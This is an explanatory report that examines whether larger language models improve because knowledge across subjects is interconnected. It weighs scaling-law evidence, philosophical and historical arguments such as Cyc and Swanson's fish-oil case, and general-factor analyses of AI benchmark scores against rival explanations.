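# Does AI capability grow with parameter count because knowledge is interconnected?

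## What grows when a model gets bigger, and what is claimed about knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeatedly choosing one. Developers have built larger and larger models, and the larger ones tend to be better at almost everything, from translation to chemistry to computer code.

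One explanation for this pattern, the connectedness hypothesis, is that learning one subject teaches a model something specific that it needs for others, so a model with room for more knowledge improves in all of them. Larger models may instead improve because they hold more separate facts, because they have better general abilities, or because their developers worked on every subject at once. None of these three explanations requires links between subjects. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model that excels in one field, because the strongest form of the hypothesis implies that the model must also know a great deal about the others.

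### Parameters, data, computation and loss

A language model is built around a neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers in that arithmetic are adjustable, and these are called parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion.

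The training data is text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and produces probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens, and the predictions touch every subject that people write about. In *Six intuitions about large language models*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives simple examples: continuing "The capital of Denmark is" requires geography, continuing "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires arithmetic, and other sentences require grammar, translation or a sense of whether a film reviewer enjoyed the film.

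Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, so lower is better. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. The loss can't reach zero, because the earlier words don't always determine the next one. For example, a sentence about a stranger's favourite colour could end in several ways.

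Finally, computation (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from some of these quantities. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the company DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one equation to the final losses:

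L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then built to test its conclusions. (The same form is older. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, trace it to work by Rosenfeld and others in 2019.)

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

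The published fit has A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. At 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the parameter term is 406.4/1,148, or about 0.35. It falls to 0.16 at 10 billion parameters and 0.07 at 100 billion. Every tenfold increase in size divides the term by about 2.2, so the reductions get smaller, from 0.19 for the first increase to 0.09 for the second.

If training text were unlimited, so that the data term vanished, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.04 and one with 100 billion a loss of 1.76. In terms of probability, the typical value (the geometric mean) given to the right token would rise from about 13% to about 17%. The published E of 1.69 puts the ceiling near 18%. A small change in this average can hide a large change on the rare tokens that require knowledge, because the average also includes every comma and every "the", which small models already predict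 well.

The constants from 2022 are now history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original graphs, fitted the equation again and got different values. There were two reasons. The original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to skew the predictions, and its fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the original authors later confirmed. The parameter term hardly moved:

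| Parameters | Parameter term, 2022 fit | Parameter term, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The re-fit changed the other terms, raising E from 1.69 to 1.82 and roughly halving the data term, from 0.16 to 0.08, at the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. The published constants implied that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The re-fit gives about 20, consistent with how Chinchilla was trained.

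Later work has questioned the form of the equation as well as its constants. Because the formula adds the two penalties, it implies that extra parameters reduce loss by the same amount however much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on two large sets of training runs and found that extra parameters instead help more when there is more data. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, giving L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. This change cuts prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same interaction in a separate set of models. If this is right, a model's parameters alone don't account for any fixed share of its performance.

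The formula also fails when text is scarce. It implies that more parameters always help, but a network far too large for its data can memorise its examples and get worse on new ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a penalty for this. In its version, a fixed amount of text has a best model size, and larger models have a higher loss even with unlimited computation.

The constants also differ between kinds of data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits 117 training runs on computer code and finds α = 0.49, so a tenfold increase in size divides the parameter term by about 3.1 rather than 2.2. However, Liu and Gore (2026) find in *Neural Scaling Universality* that exponents of one third in both terms fit the original Chinchilla data well. They take one side in a dispute over whether the law reflects the make-up of the data or generic properties of the networks.

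The 2022 figures are good enough for this report. In all these versions, loss falls smoothly and with diminishing returns as parameters increase, when data is ample.

### Why parameter count is hard to isolate

Comparing well-known models of different sizes shows less about the effect of size than it seems to, mainly because other things usually change along with size. A developer who keeps to 20 tokens per parameter and makes a model ten times larger also trains it on ten times as much text, and so uses about a hundred times as much computation. Under that rule, using the 2024 constants, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.40, and roughly half of that reduction comes from the extra text.

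This rule describes only some of the models in use. Around 2021, several large models had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was then trained with roughly the same computation as one of them, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for training computation. Developers who expect heavy use now train small models on far more text, because a small model takes less computation to run. A small recent model can therefore beat a large old one, but comparing the two reveals little about the effect of size.

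Parameter count is also ambiguous, though only slightly for ordinary networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original Chinchilla paper allows three readings of "parameter count" that differ by up to 15.2%, and that its main results hold under all three. The ambiguity is greater for mixture-of-experts models, in which parts of the network are split into many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The routing is learned in training, and nobody assigns an expert to a subject. Mixtral 8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token. The larger number is a better guide to how much the model could store, and the smaller one to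 how much arithmetic each prediction takes. A claim that capability grows with parameter count therefore has to specify which count is meant.

For many of the strongest models, outsiders know neither number. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Researchers have tried to estimate size from the outside. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) offers only lower bounds for 21 closed models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and infers size from the share they get right. His estimates can be off by a factor of about three in either direction.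 Because they are based on knowledge, they also cannot serve as independent evidence that size brings knowledge. The cleanest comparisons come from families of models with published sizes, where one team kept the data and training method the same and changed only N.

### Three strengths of the connectedness hypothesis

The L in the Chinchilla formula is a single average loss, with no breakdown by subject. Wei suggests thinking of it as a weighted sum of the losses on a huge number of separate tasks. These losses need not all fall when the sum falls. Grammar may already be as good as it will get while mathematics improves a great deal. The connectedness hypothesis is a claim about how the losses on different tasks depend on one another.

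To make the claim testable, suppose a developer adds text on subject i to the training data of a model with N parameters and leaves the text on subject j unchanged. T(i→j, N) is how much more the loss on j falls than it would if the developer had added the same amount of equally rich text on something else. T measures transfer, which is a change in performance on one subject caused by training on another. A negative value is called interference. Without the comparison to other text, T would also count benefits that any good writing would have brought.

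The weak form of the hypothesis is that T is positive for some pairs of subjects. For example, chemistry helps with pharmacology because a model that has learned how enzymes work can more easily predict a text on why grapefruit juice strengthens certain drugs. This form could be true even if most subjects were unrelated.

The middle form of the claim is that T is positive for most pairs. Help must then extend well beyond obvious neighbours, for instance from the history of shipping to the law of insurance, or from music to acoustics and then to the design of concert halls.

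The strong form adds size and makes two claims. The first is that T grows with N, so a large model's knowledge of chemistry helps it more with pharmacology than a small model's does. The second is that top performance in any one subject needs breadth, so no specialist (a model trained or adapted for a single subject) can match the best generalist, however much text on its own subject it has. The first claim could be true and the second false, because help between subjects might grow with size while a specialist could still replace that help with more text from its own field.

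The weak and middle forms do not by themselves explain why larger models are better, since they concern subjects and not size. They also need the premise that small models lack the room to learn the helpful subjects properly. A larger model would then learn more chemistry and so improve at pharmacology, even if each piece of chemistry were no more useful than before. Arguments for connectedness often omit this premise. It matters because it makes the hypothesis depend partly on storage capacity, which is also the basis of the simplest rival hypothesis.

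### Three rival explanations

The storage explanation is that larger models improve because they hold more separate facts and skills. Li gives the example of the year a Chinese university's hacking contest began. A model can't work out the answer, 2014, from general understanding, so it must have stored it. A larger model has room for that date as well as the length of a minor river and the ruling in a little-known court case, so its scores in computing, geography and law all rise, even though none of these facts helps with the others.

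The shared-machinery explanation points to general abilities that any rich data would teach, such as keeping track of a definition. A lease may define "the Tenant" on its first page and use the term forty pages later, and a computer program may define a variable at the top and use it at the bottom. A larger model that is better at tracking definitions will do better on both contracts and code. Training on contracts would then improve its code, but so would training on novels, where the reader has to remember how characters are related, so the improvement would not depend on anything specific to law. Wei, who calls his own reasons for the success of scaling "hand-wavy", offers one of each kind: large models can memorise more facts, and they can learn complex rules of thumb where small ones learn only simple correlations.

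The parallel-effort explanation holds that scores rise together because developers work on every subject at the same time. For example, a company might release a model ten times larger than its last, having also paid mathematicians to write out solutions, licensed medical textbooks and generated millions of programming exercises. Scores in mathematics, medicine and programming would all rise because the company's budget funded work on each. This explanation applies to comparisons between commercial products. It explains little when one team trains a series of models on identical data, as in the experiments behind the Chinchilla formula, because the larger models get no special attention in any subject.

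The border between connectedness and shared machinery is not sharp. Arithmetic, for example, is a school subject with its own textbooks, but accounting, physics and cookery also use it as a tool. Under the definition of T, the benefit of training on arithmetic counts as connectedness if only text containing arithmetic would have produced it, and as shared machinery if other rich text would have worked just as well. Many real cases will be a matter of degree.

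All four explanations can be partly true, even of a single answer. Suppose a larger model correctly calculates a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and a smaller model gets it wrong. The larger model may have stored the standard dose, which the smaller one had no room for. It may have kept track of the patient's weight from the first line of the question. It may have used physiology to infer that the drug would build up in the blood. And its developer may have bought ten thousand practice questions of this type. The dispute is over how much each of these contributes, and measuring that requires experiments that change one while holding the others fixed.

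## Is human knowledge itself interconnected?

The connectedness hypothesis assumes that what people know about one subject affects what they can work out about another. This idea is older than language models, and philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have argued over it using scientific practice, hand-built programs and word statistics. Whether neural networks use such links is a separate question that only experiments on networks can answer.

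### Evidence from anywhere

The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated the premise in its broadest form. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argues that parts of the mind, such as those for seeing or parsing a sentence, are specialised modules. Each handles one kind of input with little access to anything else the person knows. He suggests that thinking and forming beliefs probably don't work this way.

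Fodor's argument starts from science. Scientific confirmation is what he calls isotropic, meaning that evidence for a hypothesis may come from any part of what people already know. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone found the connection. Tree rings have since provided an example. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a jump in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedar rings from the years 774–775, and the leading explanation is a violent outburst from the Sun. Fodor adds that how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the whole body of accepted beliefs, because scientists prefer hypotheses that keep the whole simple. If ordinary belief resembles science in these respects, a mechanism limited to information from one subject could not produce it.

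Ordinary thought may not be like science in this respect, because a scientific community can spend decades looking for distant evidence, while a person deciding whether to take an umbrella considers very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes a rival view that the mind, including reasoning, is modular "through and through". Isotropy also concerns only what may turn out to be relevant, so it leaves open how often distant evidence matters. And if anything might be relevant, a reasoner has no obvious place to stop looking. Fodor thought that cognitive science had made almost no progress on thought, perhaps because thought isn't modular.

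### The breadth hypothesis and Cyc

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, with a longer version in 1991), the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum turned the premise that knowledge is interconnected into an engineering plan. They began with the expert systems of the time, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement with hand-written if-then rules. These did well within their subject but made absurd mistakes outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, they wrote, might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People have more to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, look for breaks as if for leaks in a pipe, switch the device off and on, or think back to the last time the car wouldn't start.

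Their breadth hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They argue that analogy works because the world has a moderate number of kinds of cause, so events that look alike in different fields often have similar causes. Reading also needs breadth. For example, a reader has to know that people travel by air and very large statues don't to understand who was flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York".

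Lenat and Feigenbaum also predicted that a program would learn faster the more it knew. They expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program could read for itself and eventually do its own research. They estimated that this would take under a million frames (structured entries, each describing a concept), about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and roughly a decade.

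Lenat had already begun the work in 1984, in a project called Cyc. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the basic idea as writing down knowledge of the world as statements of logic, then having a computer combine them to reach conclusions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of effort had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. According to Liu, in *Cyc*, the project had reached 30 million rules after 40 years and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years, four times the predicted money and ten times the predicted labour. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence.

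Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. The developers had to add information to Cyc for this project, so three decades of general knowledge had not covered everything the task required.

This history is strong evidence against the forecast but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because Cyc tested several ideas at once: that breadth helps, that formal logic is a good way to represent common sense, and that typing in facts by hand can start self-sustaining learning. The failure could have come from any one of these being wrong. But the acceleration that Lenat expected from breadth never came, so Cyc does not support the hypothesis either.

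### Learning words from passages that don't contain them

Better evidence comes from a puzzle about children's vocabulary. American pupils in late primary and early secondary school learn 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading. They read about 50 paragraphs a day, but in experiments they learn only about one tested word for every 20 paragraphs. At that rate, they would learn only 2.5 words a day.

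Landauer and Dumais (*A Solution to Plato's Problem*, 1997) proposed that the experiments miss most of the learning, because a passage also improves a reader's grasp of words that don't appear in it. This is possible if a body of knowledge contains, in their phrase, "vast numbers of weak interrelations". They tested the idea with a program that used latent semantic analysis.

The program starts with a table that Landauer and Dumais built from 30,473 encyclopedia articles. Each column is a passage from one article, each row is one of the 60,768 different words that appear in at least two passages, and each cell is the number of times that word occurs in that passage. The program gives less weight to words like "the", which occur everywhere and reveal little about any passage. It then uses a technique called singular value decomposition to find the patterns that best reconstruct the whole table,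 and keeps only the 300 most important. This reduces each word from a list of 30,473 numbers to a list of 300. The program treats two words as similar in meaning if their lists point in nearly the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

Landauer and Dumais use a story about three houses to explain why compression helps. Jack, on a hill, estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill draws a triangle from these estimates. Jack then mentions that the houses stand on one straight road. The two shorter distances must therefore add up to the longest, so Jill changes the figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9, using each estimate to correct the others. Representing 60,768 words in 300 dimensions imposes the same sort of constraint on a much larger scale. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom share a passage, but both occur with "cars", and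 the compressed table can place them close together.

The program then answered 80 four-option synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. It scored 64.4%, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5% on the same questions. After a correction for guessing, the program scored 52.5%, compared with 16% without any compression and 13% with only two or three dimensions. It did poorly without compression because words no longer constrain one another when there are too many dimensions. In this program at least, extra capacity did not automatically produce more connection.

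To separate direct from indirect learning, Landauer and Dumais replaced test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of passages. This let them control how often the program met each word while they varied how much other text it read. They measured knowledge of a word by a score z, which is how far the similarity of the right answer stood above the average for the wrong ones, in standard deviations. The results fitted this equation:

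z = 0.128 × log(0.076T) × log(31.91S)

T is the total number of passages, S is the number containing the word, and the logarithms are to base 10. Because the two logarithms are multiplied, a learner gains more from meeting a word if it has read more other text. For a word that has appeared in two passages, z is 0.53 if the program has read 2,500 passages and 0.76 if it has read 25,000.

They applied the equation to a simulated pupil who had already read 25,000 passages. Reading one more paragraph taught the pupil about 0.05 of a word that appeared in it and 0.15 of a word that didn't. At 50 paragraphs a day, the pupil gains 10 words a day, three quarters of them indirectly. The indirect effect on any single word is tiny (for a word met twice before, z rises from 0.75809 to 0.75810), but it applies to tens of thousands of words at once.

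The three-quarters figure comes from a simulation, not from measurements of children. Landauer and Dumais also varied the amount of other text but not its subject. The average would look the same even if an article on engines improved the program's grasp of "gearbox" and did nothing for "sonnet". The study is therefore good evidence that word meanings are densely linked, but it doesn't show how far the links reach across subjects.

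### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help treat Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply, usually in the cold. He got the idea by combining two sets of medical papers whose authors hardly cited each other. One set reported that patients with the syndrome tended to have unusually viscous blood, with platelets that clumped easily. The other reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and reduced clumping. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge" because the findings were all in print but nobody had connected them.

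A clinical trial partly supported Swanson's hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) recovered the connection semi-automatically by linking statements that software had extracted from the medical literature. So a largely mechanical procedure can recover such a connection, at least when its designers already know it exists.

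Swanson's case proves that valuable links between literatures exist, but it is weak evidence that they are common. A thousand specialised literatures form 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs could yield nothing even if one led to a good discovery. Both of Swanson's literatures also belonged to medicine. The case fits much better with the weak form of the connectedness hypothesis, in which some pairs of subjects help each other, than with the middle form, in which most do.

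### The case for separate fields

By contrast, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, which means that links within a part are much stronger than links between parts. His example is a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room, but differences between rooms last far longer. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and is affected in the long run only by the average temperatures of the other rooms.

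If knowledge has this structure, someone learning one field needs only a few summary results from other fields, and can pick those up without studying the other fields themselves. A cardiologist, for example, needs to know that a certain drug thins the blood, but rarely needs the chemistry that explains why.

Simon's picture allows for weak links between parts, so the disagreement with Landauer and Dumais is partly about how much those links add up to. Suppose a judgement draws on 10 facts from its own field, each contributing 1 unit, and on 1,000 facts from elsewhere, each contributing 0.01. Each outside fact is negligible, but together they contribute as much as the inside ones. If only 50 outside facts bear on the judgement, they contribute less than 5% of the total. The number of links between fields therefore matters as well as their strength, and neither work gives that number for subjects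 such as chemistry and law.

Lenat and Feigenbaum are interested in breadth, but they hold that most of a program's power comes from knowledge specific to its task, and that only a small part of this knowledge can be applied to other fields without losing most of its power. They estimate that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence. One of their examples is Dendral, a program that used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules. For the formula C20H43N, 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms were possible given only the geometry of space. Rules about chemical bonds, mass spectra and basic chemistry cut these to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum even describe knowledge as a whole as "a set of self-supporting buttes", meaning steep hills that stand apart.

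Human careers are also strong evidence that expertise in every field is unnecessary. A surgeon can be excellent while knowing nothing about contract law, and professions train people for years in narrow areas because it works. But careers are weak evidence about a learner that has seen only one field, because no surgeon has learned only surgery. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the time between birth and age 21 at 200,000 hours, and much of it goes on learning what they call consensus reality, such as the facts that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. Surgeons also work with anaesthetists, pharmacists and statisticians, so some links between fields depend on people working together rather than on one person knowing both. And people specialise partly because life is short, so a learner with far more time and memory might benefit from more breadth than any human could acquire.

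### Having links and needing them

Knowledge can have links that a learner doesn't need. In 1985, a person had to know both literatures to think of the fish-oil idea. Once Swanson had published it and doctors had run a trial, a textbook on Raynaud's could state the result in a sentence. A student could then learn it without reading anything about fish oil and platelets, even though the two subjects were as closely linked as before. Lenat and Feigenbaum call the specific knowledge of a field "nuggets of compiled hindsight", and much of what a mature field teaches may have become easier to learn in this way.

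The stored result is enough when the question resembles ones the field has already answered. The breadth hypothesis concerns unfamiliar questions. In another of Lenat and Feigenbaum's examples, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still take large parts, but that a small one might fall through. A program with only the usual rules for scheduling factory work has no rule for this case. A specialist might therefore match a generalist on an exam in its field but do worse on a problem that nobody in the field has met before.

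## Why do scores on unrelated tests rise together?

A model that beats another at competition mathematics usually beats it at programming and graduate-level science too. The connectedness hypothesis predicts this pattern, because if learning one subject helps a model with others, models that are good at one subject should tend to be good at the rest. But the three rival explanations also predict it, and so do some simple statistical models in which no ability affects any other. The pattern is therefore much weaker evidence for the connectedness hypothesis than it first seems.

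### Correlation and the general factor

Suppose five models take an exam in chemistry and another in law:

| Model | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 60 |

The correlation r measures how closely the two columns move together. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no such trend. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average from its scores, multiply the two differences for each model, and add up the products, which gives 800 here. Dividing by 1,000, the largest sum possible for scores this spread out, gives r = 0.8. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' positions (first, second and so on) instead of their scores, and is also 0.8 here.

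Principal component analysis reduces many columns of scores to a few combined scores that capture most of the differences between models. It first rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the two exams count equally and the total variance is 2. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. For two positively correlated exams, it is (chemistry + law)/√2. Its variance is 1 + r, or 1.8, which is 90% of the total. The second component, (chemistry − law)/√2, shows whether a model is relatively better at chemistry or at law and accounts for the other 10%.

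If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. When the tests are uncorrelated, this is 1/K, or 20% for five tests, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

Test scores have a general factor when a single component dominates their variation and every test has a positive weight in it. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively and proposed a single general intelligence as the reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human tests. It also distinguishes the claim that scores have this pattern from the claim that a single ability causes it. A table of scores is enough to check the first claim, but the second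 needs other evidence.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. How models rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts their ranking on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

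In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar. The analysis covers benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, with estimates for missing scores. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It is high for models that do well on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as operating a computer, but relatively badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

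The data came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(g − d)))

Here g is the model's index, d is the index at which a model would score 50%, and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. The fitting procedure estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its scores, and the predictions match actual scores well. But a specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent in its field, so the index is a poor guide to whether specialists can match generalists.

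Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger sample of 591 models and, as Krakauer reports, found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. They described the factor as measuring achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled the knowledge that people accumulate and they found little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That description is compatible with the storage explanation.

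Krakauer himself collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
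|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets these figures to mean that developers first followed the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. The 64% is too uncertain to support this, because it comes from only four models. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests to remove any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The fall from 92% to 80% is slightly better supported, but it still compares only eight models with seven.

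Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. After it, a model's remainders on the five tests must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. For five equally weighted tests, the average correlation should be about −0.25 even without trade-offs. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53.

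The three estimates of about 50%, 66% and 90% are hard to compare. Krakauer used five well-known sets of questions, while Epoch AI's benchmarks included video and computer use, where models differ in other ways.

### Release date, size and shared data

A model from 2019 will score lower than a model from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on different tests will be highly correlated in a sample that spans those years, whatever the reason for the progress. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024, so the second benchmark's rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

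Krakauer tried to remove this effect. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line to scores against release date, then analysed each model's distance above or below the line. The first component fell from 90% to 77%, so steady improvement over time explains some of the general factor but not most of it. This correction doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time. A company may launch a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

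Model size is the suspected cause here, whereas most studies of this kind would treat it as a confounder. If the storage explanation is entirely correct, three models of increasing size might hold 20%, 40% and 60% of the facts in both chemistry and law. Their scores in the two subjects would then correlate perfectly, although no fact about chemistry helps with law. The connectedness and shared-machinery explanations also predict high correlations, so a high correlation doesn't show how size raises scores. Correcting for size would remove the effect that needs explaining, and it is rarely possible anyway, since Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models.

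Shared training data has a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer that cleans that text better than its rivals will improve its model in every subject the text covers. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them. Both practices can make scores rise together even when the subjects have no link to each other.

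### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for progress in every subject. The deep world is closest to the shared-machinery explanation, and the contingent world is the parallel-effort explanation on a large scale.

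Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep world and the contingent world. If a company releases three models that score 40, 50 and 60 in mathematics and 45, 55 and 65 in law, it raised one ability twice in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world it improved mathematics and law separately each time. The scores, their correlation and the first component are the same in both worlds. The scores would differ only if the company neglected a subject such as law, which would still improve in the deep world but stay at 45 in the contingent one. But companies have good reason not to neglect a subject that has a popular benchmark.

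The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers its second component slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, because much of it would be unnecessary if one ability governed everything. This isn't conclusive, since material for one industry might also improve a model's work in others. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training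 data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

Under the connectedness hypothesis, subjects are distinct, as in the contingent picture, but work on one partly carries over to others. The hypothesis therefore matches neither world exactly. The same dispute arose over human intelligence, so psychologists have studied mathematical models of both possibilities.

### A general factor without a general ability

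The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests is enough to produce a general factor. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills, so being good at one is unrelated to being good at any other. Each test draws on 600 of them at random, and a score is the sum of a test-taker's strengths in those 600. Any two tests then share about 360 skills, which is 60% of 600. The shared skills supply about 60% of the variance in each test, so the correlation is about 0.6. In general, if each test draws on a proportion p of the skills, the variance of a score is proportional to p and the covariance of two scores to p², so their correlation is p²/p = p.

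The first component of twelve such tests would explain (1 + 11 × 0.6)/12, or 63%, of the variance. That is close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found with 12 benchmarks, yet Thomson's model contains no general ability and no skill that helps another. Its general factor only summarizes how much the tests overlap.

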